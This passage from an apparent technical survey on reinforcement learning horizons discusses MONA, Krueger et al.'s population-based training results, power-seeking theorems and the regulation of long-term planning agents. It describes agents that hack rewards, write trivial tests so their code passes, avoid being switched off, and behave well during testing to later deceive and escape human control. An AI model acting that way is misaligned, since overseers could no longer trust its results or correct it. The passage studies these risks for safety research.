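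Filan raises a related objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, that people who imagine the consequences of an action can be deceived by the imagined outcome just as they could be by the real one. Lindner concedes that a policy that exploits this could be optimal under MONA, but thinks agents are unlikely to learn it. The danger arises when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way the agent would obtain it. An overseer who foresees neither will not reward the first step, and one who foresees both will reject it.

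The designer must also decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe. For instance, an overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its results after a day. The designer can also keep steps short and let the agent optimize over a fixed number of them, relying on the overseer's approval to account for later steps. This limit gives full weight to rewards within it and none to rewards beyond it, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually.

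A longer horizon usually means higher measured reward and a greater risk of hacking, but there are exceptions. In an example from the paper, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns a total of 91, the best possible result, while one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon may also learn a hack if it completes the first part by accident and is then close enough to the reward to learn the rest.

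### Selection can favour long-term behaviour

An agent can learn to pursue later rewards even when its learning algorithm has a short horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

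| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is optimal only if γ is above 0.5. An agent trained at γ = 0 should always defect. Cooperation here represents any action that sacrifices present reward to influence the future, such as a recommender system changing its users' interests to make their clicks easier to predict.

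With γ = 0, REINFORCE learned to defect, as intended. When the researchers added population-based training, the agents often learned to cooperate instead. This method trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

This happens because the two processes measure success differently. If an agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is p − 0.5p − 0.5, or 0.5p − 0.5, which rises with p. REINFORCE at γ = 0 uses only the immediate reward, which cooperating reduces whatever the previous move was, so it lowers p. Population-based training compares the rewards that agents receive, which include the benefits of their earlier cooperation, so it favours agents with a high p. Large populations and short intervals between selections made cooperation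 more common.

Even without selection between agents, Q-learning at γ = 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent could not observe its previous move and usually repeated it, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gave −0.5. This made cooperation look better over a single step than it was.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several agents trade places among separate copies of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates still gives up immediate reward, but the benefit goes to the next agent in that copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten agents and selection after every step.

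In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not prevent this.

The same problem could affect MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards when it chooses an action, but the proof covers only the training objective for that action. If a developer trained many MONA models to write tests and code, then kept the one whose code passed the most of its own tests, this selection would favour trivial tests again. To avoid this, the developer would have to select models without using the flawed long-term score. A model could also pursue long-term goals that it acquired before this training or through goal misgeneralization. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk when they warn that a model's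 trained "character" might lead it to hack.

### Discounting and keeping options open

Another argument for short horizons is that agents with long ones may try to keep many options open, including by gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes this precise by defining the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

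where V\*(s) is the optimal value of the state and R(s) the reward for being in it. The average covers many possible reward functions. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do from that state across a range of goals.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end where the agent stays forever has a power of 0.5. A junction where it can choose among three such dead ends has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three random numbers.

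Now suppose an agent can enter a dead end immediately, or pass through 20 states, the last of which is the junction. The longer route is optimal with probability

0.5 + 0.25γ²⁰,

which is about 70% at γ = 0.99 and 53% at γ = 0.9. If the junction is the only state on the way, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities are 75% and 73%. A lower discount factor therefore does much to weaken the preference for distant options and little to weaken it for nearby ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that short-sighted optimal policies may tend to gather short-term power, and far-sighted ones long-term power.

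The main theorem about options holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1, so it does not by itself show that power-seeking increases with γ. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with at least the same choices as another, and the agent cannot return after taking the other action, then the first leads to at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards to states. The theorem concerns averages over possible rewards, but a designer does not choose a reward at random. The related results on behaviour concern optimal policies, which a trained agent may not have learned.

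The definition also covers harmless behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that staying put, if the agent can do so, is maximally power-seeking when γ = 1, meaning that later rewards are not discounted. Staying put keeps all the agent's options open, but this is very different from taking control of resources that people need.

### The dispute over long-term planning agents

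Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that agents that plan for the long term have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if they get the opportunity. Tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because it could behave well during testing. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

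Cohen and colleagues say that rigorous technical and regulatory work would have to come before any permission to develop dangerously capable agents of this kind. Knox responds in the lecture slides on reward design that methods for specifying better reinforcement learning problems are part of that work. These methods include checking whether a reward ranks outcomes as people would, and keeping shaping separate from the task reward.

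The two positions are compatible, since Knox does not claim this work is complete. Knox also wants researchers to identify tasks where nobody should use reward design because its dangers cannot be fixed. A designer can check a reward without relying on the agent to behave honestly in a test, but can check only the outcomes that someone has thought of. Even a correct reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with the signal that delivers the reward. MONA addresses part of this gap by removing the incentive for long plans that the overseer does not understand.

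Regulators who adopted such restrictions could not identify long-term planning agents by the training discount factor alone. Krueger's agents learned to invest in the future at γ = 0, and a MONA agent can follow long plans that its overseer approves of. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Under this rule, a MONA agent that works for a day between evaluations would probably face stricter requirements than one that works for a minute, even though both train with a horizon of one step.
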